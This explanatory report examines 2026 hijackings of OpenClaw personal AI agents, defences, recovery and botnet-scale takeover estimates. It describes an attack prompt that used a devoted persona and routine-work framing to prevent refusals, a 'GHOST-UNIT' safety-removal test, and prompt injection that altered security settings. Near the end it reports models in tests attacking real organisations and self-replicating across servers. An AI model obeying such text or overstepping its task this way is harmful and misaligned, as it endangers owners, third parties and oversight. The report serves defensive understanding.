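Symantec received the operators' entire working prompt because an attack tool has to send the model its full instructions and list of tools. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the list had about 74 tools, covering scanning the internet, breaking into several common types of web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. The prompt told the model to find targets, infect them and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps, without asking anyone for approval. The operators called this "Skynet" mode, after the hostile computer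 system in the *Terminator* films.

Such an agent would be expensive to run if its operators paid for the model themselves, but when they use a stranger's model, the stranger pays. Suppose the program has to resend 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at each step. Over 100,000 steps, that makes a billion tokens. At a dollar per million, those tokens would cost $1,000, or ten times Joan's monthly limit, before counting the model's answers.

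The prompt also tried to stop the model from refusing. One part described reading password files and API keys as routine development work. Another told the model to play a fictional companion who was devoted to the operator and considered any refusal a betrayal. Operators would need such tricks mainly for commercial models, which they might reach through a company's unprotected gateway or with a stolen key.

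Symantec saw only what the operators wanted the agent to do, because the decoy never ran the tools. It therefore recorded no scans, break-ins or infected machines. The figure of 100,000 is a limit in the instructions, not a count of attacks. The tool for controlling a botnet doesn't prove that the operators had one.

A second request arrived a day later from a different address. It asked the model to decode a string that contained a script for installing a Monero cryptocurrency miner. The script seemed to be written for servers that manage security cameras. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the script would also have hidden the miner and erased logs. The decoy captured it without running it. The script is better evidence of a practical plan than the long prompt, because it was aimed at a particular kind of machine and had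 a clear way to make money.

Symantec's researchers acknowledge that none of the techniques was new, but argue that combining them in one agent lets less skilled people run large attacks. That may be true, but it depends on whether the agent can complete an attack, which the decoy could not test. A model on an open server may be too weak to plan a long attack, or may lose track of its task after a few hundred steps. In June, Sysdig (2026) had already observed an attack tool that used a stranger's model, but that tool's targets were all on private or practice networks, while the agent that Symantec captured had instructions to search the whole internet.

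The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were unrelated to this agent. Their senders were mainly looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Way in | What attackers took or wanted | Did they take over an owner's agent? | Command channel | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
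| Cline package | Stolen publishing token | Nothing known | No, the update installed a new, inactive one | None | About 4,000 downloads |
| NadMesh | MCP servers, Docker and other weakly protected services | Cloud and model credentials | No | Web requests to a central server | At an early stage in July |
| Carbonato | Open Docker daemons | AI keys first, then other credentials | No, it installed its own | Telegram, with a separate login tunnel | Unclear |
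| Symantec's captured agent | Open model servers, then flaws in web software (planned) | Free model use, credentials and mining income (planned) | No | Unclear, but its tools included botnet controls | No victims observed |

None of these attackers took over an agent that its owner was already using. Carbonato came closest to the botnet of agents that researchers had warned about, since its operators gave orders in plain language to agents on many people's machines, but they had installed those agents themselves.

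Operators have practical reasons to install their own agent instead of hijacking the owner's. An intruder who controls the whole computer can read the owner's keys directly and doesn't need to persuade the owner's agent to hand them over. A newly installed agent is also the same on every machine, while owners' agents differ in their models, permissions and spending limits, and some would refuse a persona like GH0ST. An owner who talks to the agent every day might also notice a change in its behaviour, whereas a second agent takes instructions only from the operators.

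Operators who use their own agents give up the owner's established identity. A fraudster who wanted to write to Joan's customers in her name would still find it easier to use the agent that already has access to her mailbox and can write in her style. Similarly, the ClawHub skill that had agents pay into a stranger's wallet worked because those agents already had money to spend.

### Decoys in the autumn

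Attackers were still looking for open AI services at the end of the year. The fraud-detection company Vectoral put 14 decoy model servers online in late October. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over the next four weeks. The first malicious request came within five hours. About three quarters of all requests only checked what the servers offered, for example by listing the models. Only about 680 addresses, or 6 percent, asked a model to write anything.

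One visitor told the model that it was an attack program called GHOST-UNIT with all its safety rules removed, and asked it to confirm this with a fixed phrase. The name resembles that of Carbonato's agent, but hackers use "ghost" too often for this to suggest a connection. The message looks like a quick test of whether the model would drop its restrictions, which an operator would want to know before giving it work.

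These visitors wanted a model and brought their own instructions, but another attacker tried to misuse an agent that was already in place. The attacker had broken into a decoy run by the security company Sekoia and stolen the credentials stored on it. The decoy imitated a server running Flowise, a program companies use to build AI agents. This was one attempt, on a fake company system rather than someone's personal agent.

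## What owners, developers and authorities did, February to December 2026

OpenClaw's developers made the program stricter in stages, and government agencies published warnings, some of them addressed to individual owners. Most of this work was meant to keep attackers out, and owners got much less help removing attackers who had already gained access.

### Stricter defaults

OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) shows roughly when the early protections reached users. Releases are numbered by date, and those with a known release date came out within about a day of the date in their number.

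Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, removed the option to run the gateway without authentication. Owners have since needed a token, a password or a login through the private-network service Tailscale. The same release added a setting that skips the control panel's device check. The setting was labelled dangerous and triggered a warning in the security audit, so owners were less likely to weaken the panel by accident.

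The audit is a command that owners run to check an installation for common mistakes, such as a panel without authentication or files that other users of the machine can read. By 22 February, OpenClaw's documentation told owners to run it regularly, and one option repaired some problems automatically.

According to *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now*, a customer guide from the hosting company Alibaba Cloud, OpenClaw made a larger change in version 2026.3.2. New installations no longer gave the agent high-risk tools, including the command line, unless the owner turned them on. Existing owners got this protection only if they reset their configuration. At the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) began blocking plugins, and some software that skills depend on, if its scanner found dangerous code or failed to finish. In May, OpenClaw (2026) added an approval step for devices that connect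 with a setup code.

| Protection | Version that introduced it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only listening | Already the default in January | Containers still listen more widely |
| Audit warning about a panel without authentication | 2026.1.24-3 | The owner has to run the audit |
| Compulsory authentication | 2026.1.29 | Weak passwords, and panels that strangers can still find |
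| Credentials hidden when the gateway displays its configuration | 2026.2.6 | Files on the disk |
| High-risk tools off in new installations | 2026.3.2 | Older installations, and owners who turn the tools on |
| Blocking of dangerous plugin code | 2026.3.31 | Malicious instructions in plain text, and owners who override the block |
| Sandbox | Available by January | Off unless the owner turns it on |

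The sandbox, which would limit the most kinds of damage, is still optional. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger advised groups and companies to turn it on and to give each set of people who trust one another a separate agent with its own credentials. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17 percent. In May, OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that some planned protections were unfinished and others were still at the research stage.

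According to Steinberger's post, the developers received 1,309 reports of security flaws between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. They closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that the senders had rated critical. Many of the invalid reports described an agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although agents are designed to run commands. But the developers also published 535 of the reports, almost five a day. Steinberger admitted that some of the fixes had taken features away from ordinary users, mostly to prevent attacks that someone with one agent on one machine would never face.

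### Whether exposure really fell

CyberDesserts reported that the number of exposed instances fell by 53 percent in six weeks, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 on 31 March. It credited owners who had installed updates, changed their firewalls or moved the panel back to local access.

The number may not have fallen. The first figure is SecurityScorecard's running total, which later kept rising, and the second is a count for one day. The earliest counts of the year were lower than 63,070, but they used narrower searches, so they don't prove a rise either.

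CyberDesserts' search also covered only four ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections, and all but 65 of the instances it found were on OpenClaw's usual port. According to Alibaba Cloud, OpenClaw has chosen a random port by default since version 2026.2.9, but it is unclear whether this applies to OpenClaw in general or only to the ready-made version that Alibaba rents out. CyberDesserts would have missed an instance on a random port even if anyone could still reach it. About 12,000 of the instances it found were on Alibaba's servers.

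If exposure did fall, the new defaults don't explain it well. Compulsory authentication arrived before the supposed peak, and a panel that requires a password still counts as exposed. OpenClaw also already accepted only local connections by default. Firewalls may explain the fall better, since Alibaba lets customers on its simpler servers close OpenClaw's public access with one click. Many people probably also tried the agent briefly and then deleted the server.

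A scan for panels cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the panel stops responding in every case. Checking the February addresses again for other services could help. CyberDesserts found that most of the exposed machines also accepted remote logins. If a machine still accepts them after its panel has disappeared, the owner has probably closed the panel or removed OpenClaw. If nothing responds, the server is probably gone. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a check.

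### What governments asked of owners

The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February that agents of this kind are a "Trojan Horse" because they are an attractive target for abuse, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan Horse for hackers*.

China took the most extensive action. Its national emergency response centre for computer security, CNCERT, published an alert on 10 March. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), from Thailand's equivalent body, relayed CNCERT's concern that weak default settings and broad permissions could expose companies in finance and energy. On 11 March, according to CyberDesserts, Chinese authorities barred government agencies and state-run enterprises from installing OpenClaw on office devices. The restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks, and bank employees had to declare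 existing installations. Private owners could still use OpenClaw, and some local governments were subsidising companies that built products on it. About half of the instances that CyberDesserts counted at the end of March were on the servers of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they asked of individual owners |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CNCERT | Control network access, be strict about where plugins come from, and install updates |
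| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Use a separate device, virtual machine or container, without administrator rights or sensitive personal data |
| 1 May | Agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Nothing directly, because the guidance is for organisations |
| 28 May | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Keep the agent away from sensitive data, limit its account, require approval for serious actions, update promptly and replace keys regularly |

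China Daily (2026) reported the first alert, and *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reported the guidelines of 22 March. Those guidelines also called on hosting companies to assess the risks and strengthen the basic protection of their servers. Cui also reported that an official alert claimed remote access to OpenClaw required no authentication. By then this was no longer true of new installations, but it was still true of some old ones.

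The five-country guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), applies to agents in general. CISA (2026) announced it in the United States. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do or the task could be dropped. If Joan followed this advice, she would have to disconnect her agent from the firm's mailbox, but access to that mailbox is the main reason she installed it. The Australian agency again addressed organisations in a later statement, which GovTech Review covered in *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

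The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) gave individual owners the most practical list of advice. It draws on the *Case Study* (2026) that IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published two weeks earlier. Joan already follows part of the advice, because her agent runs on a rented server rather than the laptop that holds her family photographs and tax returns. Martin runs his on the laptop he uses for everything, which goes against both the Singaporean and the Chinese advice.

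### Who can stop a hijacked agent

The owner can usually act fastest. Joan can shut down her server within a minute or two of noticing a problem. Sending the agent a message to stop is less reliable, because the message passes through the same gateway and model that are causing the problem. ThaiCERT mentions a Meta employee working on AI security who could not stop OpenClaw from deleting a large number of her emails, apparently the emptied-inbox case described earlier. No attacker was involved, but a hijacker could deliberately make an agent ignore its owner.

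The company that provides the model can cancel the agent's API key, which makes the next request fail. The agent may still carry on, because OpenClaw can switch to a second provider if the owner has set one up. An intruder with command-line access does not need the model at all. The company also may not notice the hijacking, because the agent's requests arrive with a valid key and may look ordinary.

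Cancelling a credential can also go wrong, as it did when Cline's developers deleted the wrong publishing token.

A hosting company can disconnect a server from the network, which stops the agent, the intruder and any cryptocurrency miner at once, but it cannot stop a thief who has already copied the keys and is using them elsewhere. It also has no control over Martin's laptop. Alibaba offers a one-click switch of this kind, but the customer has to press it.

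If the attacker sends orders through a chat service, the service can close the attacker's account. With Carbonato, closing the account would have blocked the orders sent through Telegram but not the separate login tunnel. The nearest documented case is Moltbook, which closed its open database within hours of Wiz's warning. Moltbook was fixing its own mistake, whereas a chat service would first have to decide whether a customer was a criminal.

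Police are the slowest to act because they have to find the attacker's servers and get court approval, often in more than one country, before they can seize anything. A seizure can cut off every machine that depends on those servers. Cleaning victims' machines would be harder with hijacked agents than with ordinary malware. Investigators can recognise a malicious program and delete it, but an attacker's line in a persona file is ordinary text among the owner's instructions, and it may be worded differently on each machine.

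As far as published accounts show, no model company, chat service or police force ended any of the attacks described earlier by shutting off the hijacked agents. Carbonato's model gateway, for example, was still running after researchers had copied its operators' files.

### Why an update does not remove an intruder

An update replaces OpenClaw's program files and closes the flaw that let the attacker in. It leaves the settings, persona file, memory and scheduled tasks unchanged, because owners normally want to keep them. A login key that the attacker added to the server also stays, and stolen API keys work until someone cancels them.

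OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a flaw in the check that was supposed to stop the agent from changing its own security settings. The developers had manually listed the settings that the agent could not change, but did not update the list when they added new ones. Someone who controlled the agent through prompt injection could therefore save changes to how it ran commands or where it sent credentials. A corrected check blocks further changes of this kind, but the gateway has no obvious way to distinguish a malicious setting saved before the fix from one that the owner chose.

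The agent's memory is a similar problem. Wang and colleagues warn that text planted there can keep influencing an agent long after its source has gone. The University of Toronto recognised part of the problem in February, when it told owners affected by the stolen-token flaw to replace their tokens and check their logs as well as update.

### Joan's recovery, step by step

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to stop the gateway, close outside access, replace the secrets, check the logs and settings, and collect evidence for a report, in that order. It does not mention the persona file, memory, scheduled tasks or rebuilding the machine. Singapore's agency recommends rebuilding from a known clean state and checking the agent's memory, but only in its list for organisations.

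Suppose Joan's agent stops working a week into the month because its model account has reached the $100 limit. The provider's usage page shows thousands of requests that she did not make. A full recovery would go like this:

1. She logs in to her hosting company's website from her laptop and blocks all traffic to and from the server. Stopping only the gateway would not be enough, because an intruder with a login key could start it again. She avoids restarting the server for now, because OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that many systems empty on restart.
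2. Still on the laptop, she cancels the model key and the Telegram bot's token, logs out the WhatsApp connection and removes the agent's access to her mailbox. If she suspects that malware on the laptop leaked the keys, she uses another device.
3. She opens the server through the hosting company's emergency console and compares SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, HEARTBEAT.md and the memory files with an old backup. She also looks through the settings, the transcripts, the list of login keys, and the scheduled tasks of both OpenClaw and the operating system. This may show her when the intruder arrived, and so which backups are safe to use.
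4. She deletes the server, creates a new one and installs the current version of OpenClaw. She copies back only text files that she has read and that date from before the break-in. She then creates new keys, with a low spending limit, and enters them on the new server.
5. She checks every account the agent could use for messages she did not send, forwarding rules she did not create, and unfamiliar devices or apps. If the intruder wrote to customers about a new bank account, she telephones them.

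Until the end of March, replacing a device's token did not end connections that were already open, according to GitLab's *Gateway device.token.rotate does not terminate active WebSocket sessions after credential rotation* (2026). An intruder who was connected at the time could have stayed connected, so it is safer to cut network access before replacing tokens. Owners also have to clean the server before creating new keys, or the intruder could copy those too.

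In the second step, changing the mailbox password would not be enough. An app connected to an account holds its own access token, which keeps working after a password change, as the FBI (2026) explained in a September notice about a phishing campaign unrelated to agents. The owner has to remove the app in the account's security settings.

### Whether owners without technical training can do this

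Zheng and colleagues wrote their June guide for owners without technical training. They reduce the advice to seven habits:

- run the agent under an ordinary user account
- install skills only from ClawHub, and scan them first
- use the sandbox when the agent browses the web
- back up files and require confirmation before risky actions
- keep keys out of chats
- pay for the model in advance
- update with care

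They also offer a skill that applies many of the settings automatically.

Paying in advance is the easiest of these measures and one of the most useful. A thief can spend only the remaining credit, and this limit works even if the owner does not understand how the theft happened.

Some of the guide's other advice is harder to follow than it looks. The guide recommends a scanner called Skill Vetter, but OpenClaw kept getting a skill of that name wrong in Spira and colleagues' tests. An owner who opens the page that Zheng and colleagues link to should get the right skill, but one who just asks the agent for it may install an impostor. An owner who downloads the guide's companion skill from its developers' website breaks the guide's rule about using only ClawHub.

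Owners would do better to install every update promptly, after making a backup, than to follow the advice to install security fixes at once and wait three to five days for anything else. According to the changelog, all seven main releases from 2026.1.29 to 2026.2.6 contained security fixes mixed in with dozens of other changes, so waiting on any of them would have delayed a security fix.

Zheng and colleagues did not test the guide on users and list such a study as future work, so it is unknown how many people could follow it. Professor Ridi, a technology expert at an Indonesian university, said in Universitas Gadjah Mada's *OpenClaw usage surges, UGM expert warns of data security risks* that many users do not fully understand the settings they see and tend to ignore requests to update. This is one expert's impression, not a measurement, but a recovery like Joan's requires much more of an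 owner than clicking on an update.

The guide is also mostly about prevention. It offers owners of hijacked agents little advice beyond replacing keys and restoring backups. Many of its readers probably could not complete the third step of Joan's recovery, which requires recognising a suspicious scheduled task or an unauthorised login key.

Such an owner can skip the inspection by giving up the old agent. On a rented server, this means cancelling the keys, deleting the server and starting again with empty persona and memory files. The owner loses the agent's notes and may never learn how the attacker got in, but doesn't have to judge whether any file is safe. The owner still has to check the connected accounts. This would be harder for Martin, who ran his agent on the laptop he used for everything else. He would have to erase the laptop and reinstall its operating system.

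## Could one operator take over a large share of these agents?

Joan's recovery deals with one hijacked agent, but several researchers have warned that a single operator could control thousands. Some mean a botnet made of the agents' computers, while others mean agents that all work towards the operator's goal. The botnet would be much easier to build.

### Three versions of the claim

In the weakest version, the operator uses the agents only to break into the computers that run them, then uses those computers as an ordinary botnet to flood websites with traffic, scan for new victims or mine cryptocurrency. To confirm this, an investigator would have to find many machines running OpenClaw that took orders from the same command servers, and show that outsiders had broken into them.

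DataDome, which sells protection against bots, reports that this has happened. According to its *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet*, criminals hijacked exposed OpenClaw servers and used them mainly to copy prices and listings from travel and retail sites, with some attempts at account theft and payment fraud. DataDome searched the internet for machines that looked like OpenClaw servers and compared them with its customers' traffic. This is reasonable evidence that unwanted traffic came from machines running OpenClaw, but not that anyone had hijacked them. The traffic could also have come from owners who asked their agents to compare air fares, or from criminals who rented cheap servers and installed OpenClaw themselves. DataDome itself notes that cheap instances attract people who want disposable servers. It gives no count of machines and no evidence that they shared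 an operator.

Instead of controlling the machines, an operator might collect their API keys into one pool of model access. Evidence of this would be keys from many owners' agents turning up with the same reseller or user. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. That theft involved one organisation's key, but a pool of this kind would need thousands from individual owners.

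In the strongest version of a takeover, the agents pursue the operator's goal using the accounts and permissions their owners gave them. To confirm this, an investigator would need to find the operator's instructions in agents belonging to many owners and show that those agents carried out new orders as they arrived.

Nobody has reported a case that combines lasting control, changeable orders and a large number of real owners, but parts of this have been shown separately. Zenity Labs used planted text to gain lasting control of an OpenClaw agent, according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). In one of the worm experiments by Zhang and colleagues, infected agents fetched their orders from a web address, so an operator could have changed the orders without reinfecting the agents. The ClawHub skill that had agents pay into a stranger's wallet used agents belonging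 to different people, but only for that purpose.

### An estimate for exposed agents

For agents that an attacker can reach directly from the internet, a rough estimate is the product of four numbers:

agents held after a month = agents reachable × share open to one method × share taken before a fix or a rival × share kept after a month

Only the first of these has a measured value, the Censys count that CyberDesserts published on 31 March.

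| Factor | Low case | High case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reachable | 63,070 | 63,070 | Measured |
| Share open to one method | 1% | 24% | Assumed |
| Share taken before a fix or a rival | 20% | 80% | Assumed |
| Share kept after a month | 20% | 70% | Assumed |
| Agents held after a month | About 25 | About 8,500 | Calculated |

One percent might fit a flaw in the code for a chat service that few owners use. The 24 percent is *ASTELD*'s figure of 15,000 directly exploitable instances divided by the Censys count. That estimate is high for this operator, who has only one method, because those 15,000 were open through several flaws.

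The share one operator could take depends on who else knows about the flaw. An attacker who found it first and automated the attack could reach most vulnerable machines within a day or two. If the flaw became public at once, other attackers would take some of those machines. On the day of the Censys count, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 3,282 addresses it classed as malicious probing OpenClaw's usual port, although other software uses that port too.

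Some captured machines would soon go offline because their owners were only trying OpenClaw on a rented server. Others would stay captured even if their owners installed every update, because an update does not remove an intruder.

The high result is more than 300 times the low one, so the estimate is useful mainly for ruling things out. Even the high result, 8,500 agents, is only 13 percent of those exposed. For the operator to hold half of them after a month, each of the three assumed shares would have to be about 80 percent, and few of the flaws published in 2026 worked on close to that share of installations.

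The figure of 8,500 applies to an ordinary botnet. A key thief needs to get into each agent only once, so in the high case the thief would start with the keys from about 12,100 agents and lose them only as owners cancelled them. If an operator wanted the agents to follow orders, the calculation would need a fifth factor, the share of captured agents whose models carry out the order. If half did, the figure would fall from 8,500 to about 4,200.

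### How this compares with Mirai

The Mirai botnet, which took over cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016, is a useful comparison because researchers measured it closely. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked it using 4.7 million monitored internet addresses that received its random scans. Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, slightly more than all the OpenClaw instances in the Censys count. It controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

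No single operator controlled all 600,000 Mirai devices. Mirai's code became public on 30 September 2016, and competing criminals soon ran their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. The September population is a fairer comparison because most of it probably belonged to the original botnet. That population was roughly 25 to 35 times the high estimate for OpenClaw.

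Mirai spread so well because manufacturers had given whole product lines the same password. It tried ten logins on each device, chosen at random from a list of only 62 common ones. OpenClaw generates a different token for each installation, so an attacker has to exploit a software flaw or an owner's carelessness.

A small botnet of servers could still do a lot of damage. Mirai needed hundreds of thousands of weak devices to attack the site Krebs on Security with just over 600 gigabits per second. If 8,500 rented servers could each send 100 megabits per second, an assumed figure, together they would send 850 gigabits per second. Their hosting companies would probably notice, though, and could disconnect them.

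Internet providers seem to be responsible for much of Mirai's decline. The number of infected devices fell 98.5 percent in five months on Telefónica's network in Colombia, and 80 to 90 percent on two other networks. OpenClaw is similarly concentrated. Three Chinese hosting companies had about half of the instances that CyberDesserts counted, so they could remove a large part of a botnet of exposed agents.

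Over seven months, 55.4 million IP addresses sent Mirai's scans, about 90 times the number of devices infected at its peak, because home devices often change address. A running total of the addresses used by hijacked agents could likewise overstate the number of agents hijacked, although servers usually change address less often.

### Agents that no scan can see

One operator could also take over agents that are not exposed to the internet. The Censys count misses Martin's laptop because its gateway accepts only local connections, but his agent still downloads updates and skills. His firewall allows these downloads because his computer requests them. A malicious program that arrives this way can also open an outgoing connection to its operator, as Carbonato did.

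Nobody knows how many such agents there are. Zhang and colleagues cite the OpenClaw project's own usage data, which showed more than 40,000 active instances in April. That is fewer than Censys had found exposed on 31 March, so the project's data probably misses many installations.

Suppose there are 500,000 agents, and an attacker publishes a poisoned OpenClaw release that stays up for eight hours, as the altered Cline package did. If 5 percent of owners installed it in that time, the attacker would control 25,000 agents, about three times the high estimate of the number of exposed agents. Both the 500,000 and the 5 percent are assumed. The attacker's code would run as part of the gateway, so the attack would not depend on manipulating the model.

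A popular skill could reach as many people over a longer period. Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, reported in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that attackers were discussing how to use skills in botnet campaigns. Discussion alone is weak evidence that they could do it, but the copied skills on skills.sh turned malicious only after people had installed them, which shows that at least one group could keep such an attack going past the first inspection.

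These routes depend on a publisher's account or a marketplace, which someone can shut down, but that would stop only new infections and leave the existing ones. The estimate for exposed agents is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which would more likely begin with a stolen publishing token than with a scan.

### What would help an operator

Most exposed agents run the same program, their owners get skills from the same marketplace, and a few companies provide most of the models. Researchers at Texas A&M (2026) sorted 470 OpenClaw security advisories by the part of the program they affected and found that weaknesses in different parts could combine into serious attacks. They warned that criminals might use hijacked agents for "botnet-scale control".

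The number of advisories is weak evidence that one operator could take over a large share of these agents, because many of the flaws need a click, an existing account or an unusual setting. Owners also run different versions, so a flaw that works on one agent may fail on another. But version differences give less protection against malicious text. Spira and colleagues asked three different agent programs to install three skills, and in 85 of 90 trials the agent chose a name that an attacker could have registered. All three programs used the same model, which was the source of the mistake.

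Spira and colleagues call their results a probable lower bound on real exposure to the attack, because other programs and marketplaces are likely to have the same weakness. That is plausible for the number of programs affected, but it does not follow for the number of computers, which they did not measure.

Defenders also benefit from what agents have in common. A marketplace can withdraw a skill for everyone at once. A model company receives each agent's persona file with every request, so it could notice the same planted sentence in files from thousands of customers. To avoid this, an operator could have a model reword the sentence for each victim, but rewording weakened the instructions in Zhang and colleagues' worm and might weaken this one too.

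A stronger argument that one operator could control many agents is that owners have already given them broad permissions. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw can change its own code and settings. Planted text could therefore get an agent to switch off its own protections. On a machine that allows administrator commands without a password, a hijacker could also change the users' passwords and keep control of the whole computer.

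Owners can withdraw these permissions. An agent that runs in a container under a restricted account, and needs approval to run commands, would be much less useful to an operator. However, the sandbox is off by default, and CyberDesserts stresses that closing a port does not change what the agent is allowed to do.

### What would get in the operator's way

The model running a hijacked agent may refuse the operator's orders. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into practice servers and copy themselves there. GPT-5.4 refused in 56 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 10 percent. An operator who gave such an order to thousands of agents would get very uneven results.

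Refusals are not dependable, though. One Chinese open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, refused none of 114 attempts at the second stage of the experiment but 327 of 421 at the third. Describing the job as a security exercise sometimes got around a refusal. Agents may also obey less alarming orders without ever refusing, and such orders are enough for many profitable crimes. In Spira and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 Codex opened a command line for the attacker in only four of ten runs, but it sent the owner's conversations to an outside address in all ten.

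Keys and bills are a more reliable obstacle. Joan can cancel her key, and unusual spending may alert her. To stay hidden, an operator would have to spend little through each key. Taking $5 a month from each of 8,500 agents would yield $42,500 worth of model access, and Joan might not notice $5 on a bill of up to $100. But $5 would not pay for much work by each agent. To keep the agents busy, the operator would have to run up noticeable bills or supply another model, as Carbonato's operators did. Supplying another model would give defenders a single gateway to close.

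Rivals would also take a share. Mirai killed competing infections on each device and shut the remote-login services through which others could get in. A criminal who hijacked Joan's server could do the same, and one of the intruders that Microsoft investigated removed other people's miners. Such competition makes it harder for any one operator to hold a large share, but it does little to protect the owners. Mirai reached its peak after its code became public, when several groups were fighting over the devices.

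Finally, most criminals may have no reason to control agents. Someone who wants to flood a website or mine cryptocurrency can use ordinary malware, which is more predictable and works on far more computers than run OpenClaw. NadMesh's operator used ordinary malware even while looking for AI services.

This argument is convincing for an ordinary botnet. It is weaker for fraud in an owner's name, because the owner's own agent is the best tool for it. But such fraud works with a few hundred well-chosen agents, so the people best placed to profit from controlling agents may not need a large share of them.

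### Whether the operator could be an AI system

In all these cases, the operator is a person or a group. But AI models also broke into strangers' systems during tests in 2026, which raises the question of whether a model could build and run such a network itself.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in its testing partner's set-up left them connected. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

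The incident most like an agent hijacking involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under its name on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. It needed an email address to register, but many email providers required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials to buy a number, but failed. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It had settled on the plan within its first 70 actions but did not publish the package until about action 1,400.

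Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter its owner's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

A malicious skill uses the same method, so the incident shows that a model can carry out most of a supply-chain attack without human help. The incident failed as an attempt to capture computers because it apparently reached no ordinary user.

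The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the incident and told the model outright that a server was on the public internet, it stopped trying to upload the package by its original route. Weaker hints did not stop it. A reminder to stay within the exercise worked in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three steps after the reminder.

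Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional one. A model could therefore start hijacking agents because it had misread a task and other people's computers looked useful, even if it was not seeking power.

Keeping control of many agents would take much more than any of these models did.

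| What lasting control would require | What happened in the four incidents |
|---|---|
| A goal that lasts for weeks | Each model worked on its assigned exercise, for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run |
| Model access that the developer cannot cut off | The models ran in tests that Anthropic and its partner could stop |
| Money and accounts | Mythos 5 got an email account but no money or phone number |
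| Coordination of many agents | Each run involved one copy of a model, working alone |
| A way to survive discovery | No model tried to hide its actions, and PyPI quickly removed the package |

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. It did not include a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions this test.

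In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar takes a sceptical view of such incidents, discussing both Anthropic's disclosure and an OpenAI test agent that entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He regards the OpenAI case mainly as a failure of containment, and argues that the basic security measures of the past three decades still determine whether an attack succeeds. He is probably right about companies that apply those measures, but many owners of personal agents do not, and they have no one to watch for intruders.

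Air and colleagues tested one of the missing abilities, the ability to run on computers that the developer does not control. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy, which attacked the next server. The chain of copies passed through Finland and reached India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

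The researchers had made this easier than it would be in practice. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and it stored login details that gave access to the whole machine. They also told the model where to find its target. In separate tests on one server, the same model succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Most importantly, each copy needed a powerful graphics processor, which Joan's cheap server does not have. An AI system that captured every exposed OpenClaw instance would therefore gain very few places to run itself.

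*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March essay by the forum writer eggsyntax, argues that an OpenClaw agent could spread by copying only the text files that define it, about 50 kilobytes in all. The larger model in Air and colleagues' tests takes up 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. The copied agent would still need a model, which it would have to pay for or access with stolen keys. It would also need somewhere to run, such as the free hosting services the essay mentions.

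The essay describes four ways to stop such agents: hosting companies could remove them, model companies could refuse to serve them, financial companies could cut off their money, and researchers could exploit flaws in their software. Agents could get around each of these, for example by switching to an open-weight model if a model company refused to serve them. Eggsyntax still expects harm similar to that of computer viruses and considers a catastrophe unlikely. But viruses can be hard to eliminate. The essay gives the example of Emotet, malware that police in eight countries acted together against in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year.

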